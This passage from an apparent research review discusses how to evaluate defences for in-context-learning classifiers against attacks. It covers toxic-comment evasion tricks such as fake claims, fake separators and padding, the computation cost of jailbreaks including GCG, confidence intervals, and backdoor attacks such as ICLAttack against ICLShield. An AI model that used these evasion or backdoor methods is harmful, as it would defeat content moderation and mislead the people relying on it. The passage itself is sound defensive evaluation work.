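No such benchmark carries over directly to an ICL classifier, because the suspicious features depend on the attack. A researcher could build one from the attacks themselves. For every attacked toxic comment, they would make a harmless twin by replacing the toxic part with an ordinary comment and leaving the false claim, the fake separators or the padding in place. The useful figure is then

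$$\text{share of attacked texts caught} - \text{share of twins flagged}.$$

Suppose one defence catches 84% of attacked comments and flags 80% of the twins, while another catches 70% and flags 10%. The first has the lower ASR, but its two rates differ by only 4 points, compared with 60 for the second, because it has mostly taught the classifier to recognise the disguise.

Twins are specially made texts, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that a defender could tune a prompt to pass them and still flag real users. The test should therefore include genuine posts that happen to contain claims, question-and-answer pairs or hidden formatting, taken from a source that was not used to build the defence.

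### How much effort an attack takes

An ASR says how often an attack succeeds but not what it costs the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the cost of jailbreaks in FLOPs, the number of basic calculations a computer performs. Running a text of $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

calculations, so 300 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model take 4.8 trillion. They add this up over every attempt and plot the share of successful attacks against the total. One summary figure is the average amount of computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded.

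Measuring the computation an attack needs can separate models with similar attack success rates. An attack that uses ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded within ten attempts 99% of the time against the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 94% of the time against the largest. Reaching a 50% success rate took 8.2 trillion calculations on the smallest model and 22.8 trillion on the largest. With GCG, it took 20 trillion on the smallest and 400 trillion on the largest.

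Much of that twentyfold rise reflects model size rather than resistance. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so $C$ is 14 times as large even if the attack needs the same number of attempts. When the attacker sends messages to a site that runs the classifier, the site also pays for that computation. For moderation, the number of messages an attacker has to send is probably a better measure, because each one risks getting the account blocked.

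The *ICL-Evader* attacks take almost no computation, since the attacker only pastes some text around the message. A defence that forced attackers to run a long search would be useful even if the search eventually succeeded. A study could measure this effect by reporting the share of attacks that succeed after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the computation used.

### Several models, several draws and an interval

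A result from one model can mislead. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, paraphrasing seemed to protect Llama-3.1-8B against jailbreaks but not Mistral-7B. A self-reminder lowered the jailbreak attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama and from 50% to 10% on Mistral. However, they tested only 20 prompts per model and ran each prompt once, although a model's responses vary between runs. The 5% rate represents one successful attack, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 24%.

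Results can also vary widely between repeats of the same experiment. Shire and Kim trained each of their detectors five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training. For their strongest detector, the threshold that performed best on the tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An ICL classifier needs no training, but the random choice of demonstrations is a similar source of variation.

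#### An interval for 4.6%

For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ texts, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With an error rate of 4.6% on 500 texts, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.046 \times 0.954}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from 2.8% to 6.4%.

AdvDemo's best-known result is also 4.6 on 500 toxic comments, but it is a fall in recall, in percentage points, rather than an error rate. The classifier caught 442 of the comments when they were clean and 419 when they were attacked. The uncertainty in that fall depends on how many individual answers changed. If 23 comments went from caught to missed and none went the other way, the margin of error is again 1.8 points. If 81 became missed and 58 became caught, the net fall is the same but the margin is 4.6 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from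 about 0 to 9 points. He and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, so the margin is at least 1.8 points but can't be calculated exactly.

Perfect scores need an interval too. When an attack fails in all $n$ independent tries, the upper end of the interval for its success rate is about $3/n$. This is 2.7% for LLaDA-Guard, where no attack succeeded on the 113 texts with three trigger words, and 0.6% for an attack that fails on all 500 toxic comments.

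None of these intervals covers the choice of demonstrations. To include it, a researcher could draw the demonstrations ten times and calculate the interval from the spread of the ten results. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the margin for the average would be

$$2.26 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points},$$

where 2.26 is the multiplier for ten results. Ehghaghi and colleagues use ten seeds and this kind of interval for every configuration.

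#### Common faults in backdoor research

The same gaps are widespread in research on backdoors in trained models. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Hardly any tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small, easy images, and only about 20% used the harder ImageNet-1K. Few reported computing costs, and many said too little about what the defence does when there is no attack.

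Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that how well a defence works depends heavily on the set-up. Those experiments used images, so they don't measure how defences perform on text. But ICL research uses SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, much as research in their field uses the easy image collections. A defence that works on SST-2 still needs to be tested on longer and messier text.

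Backdoor research on ICL does better at testing attacks that leave every label correct, which Abad and colleagues criticise the field for rarely doing. ICLAttack, the main attack used to test ICLShield, is one such attack.

### The age of the tested models

Most of the evidence on ICL defences comes from models that are now old. Yu et al. tested DARD on LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023. He et al. published their results in January 2026, but they used Llama 3.1 8B, chosen from the latest small models available in late 2024. The newest models Ren et al. used to test ICLShield were Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, both from 2024. None of these defence tests includes a model released in 2026. Niloy and Rahaman ran their jailbreak tests in 2026, but they too used models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

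He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have different weaknesses. On the toxicity task, for instance, Fake Claim did so little damage to DeepSeek V3.1, from August 2025, that a defence against it could improve results only slightly.

With a different model, the harm from a defence could change even more than its benefit. On illicit promotion, the undefended Llama classifier misses 4.3% of advertisements and flags 13.4% of harmless texts, while DeepSeek misses 25.2% and flags 6.5%. A warning that makes the model flag more text can catch few additional advertisements on Llama and could add many false alarms. On DeepSeek, the same warning might catch enough ordinary advertisements to raise accuracy. Anyone with a newer model should therefore measure its misses and false alarms without a defence, then rerun the attacks on it before choosing a defence.
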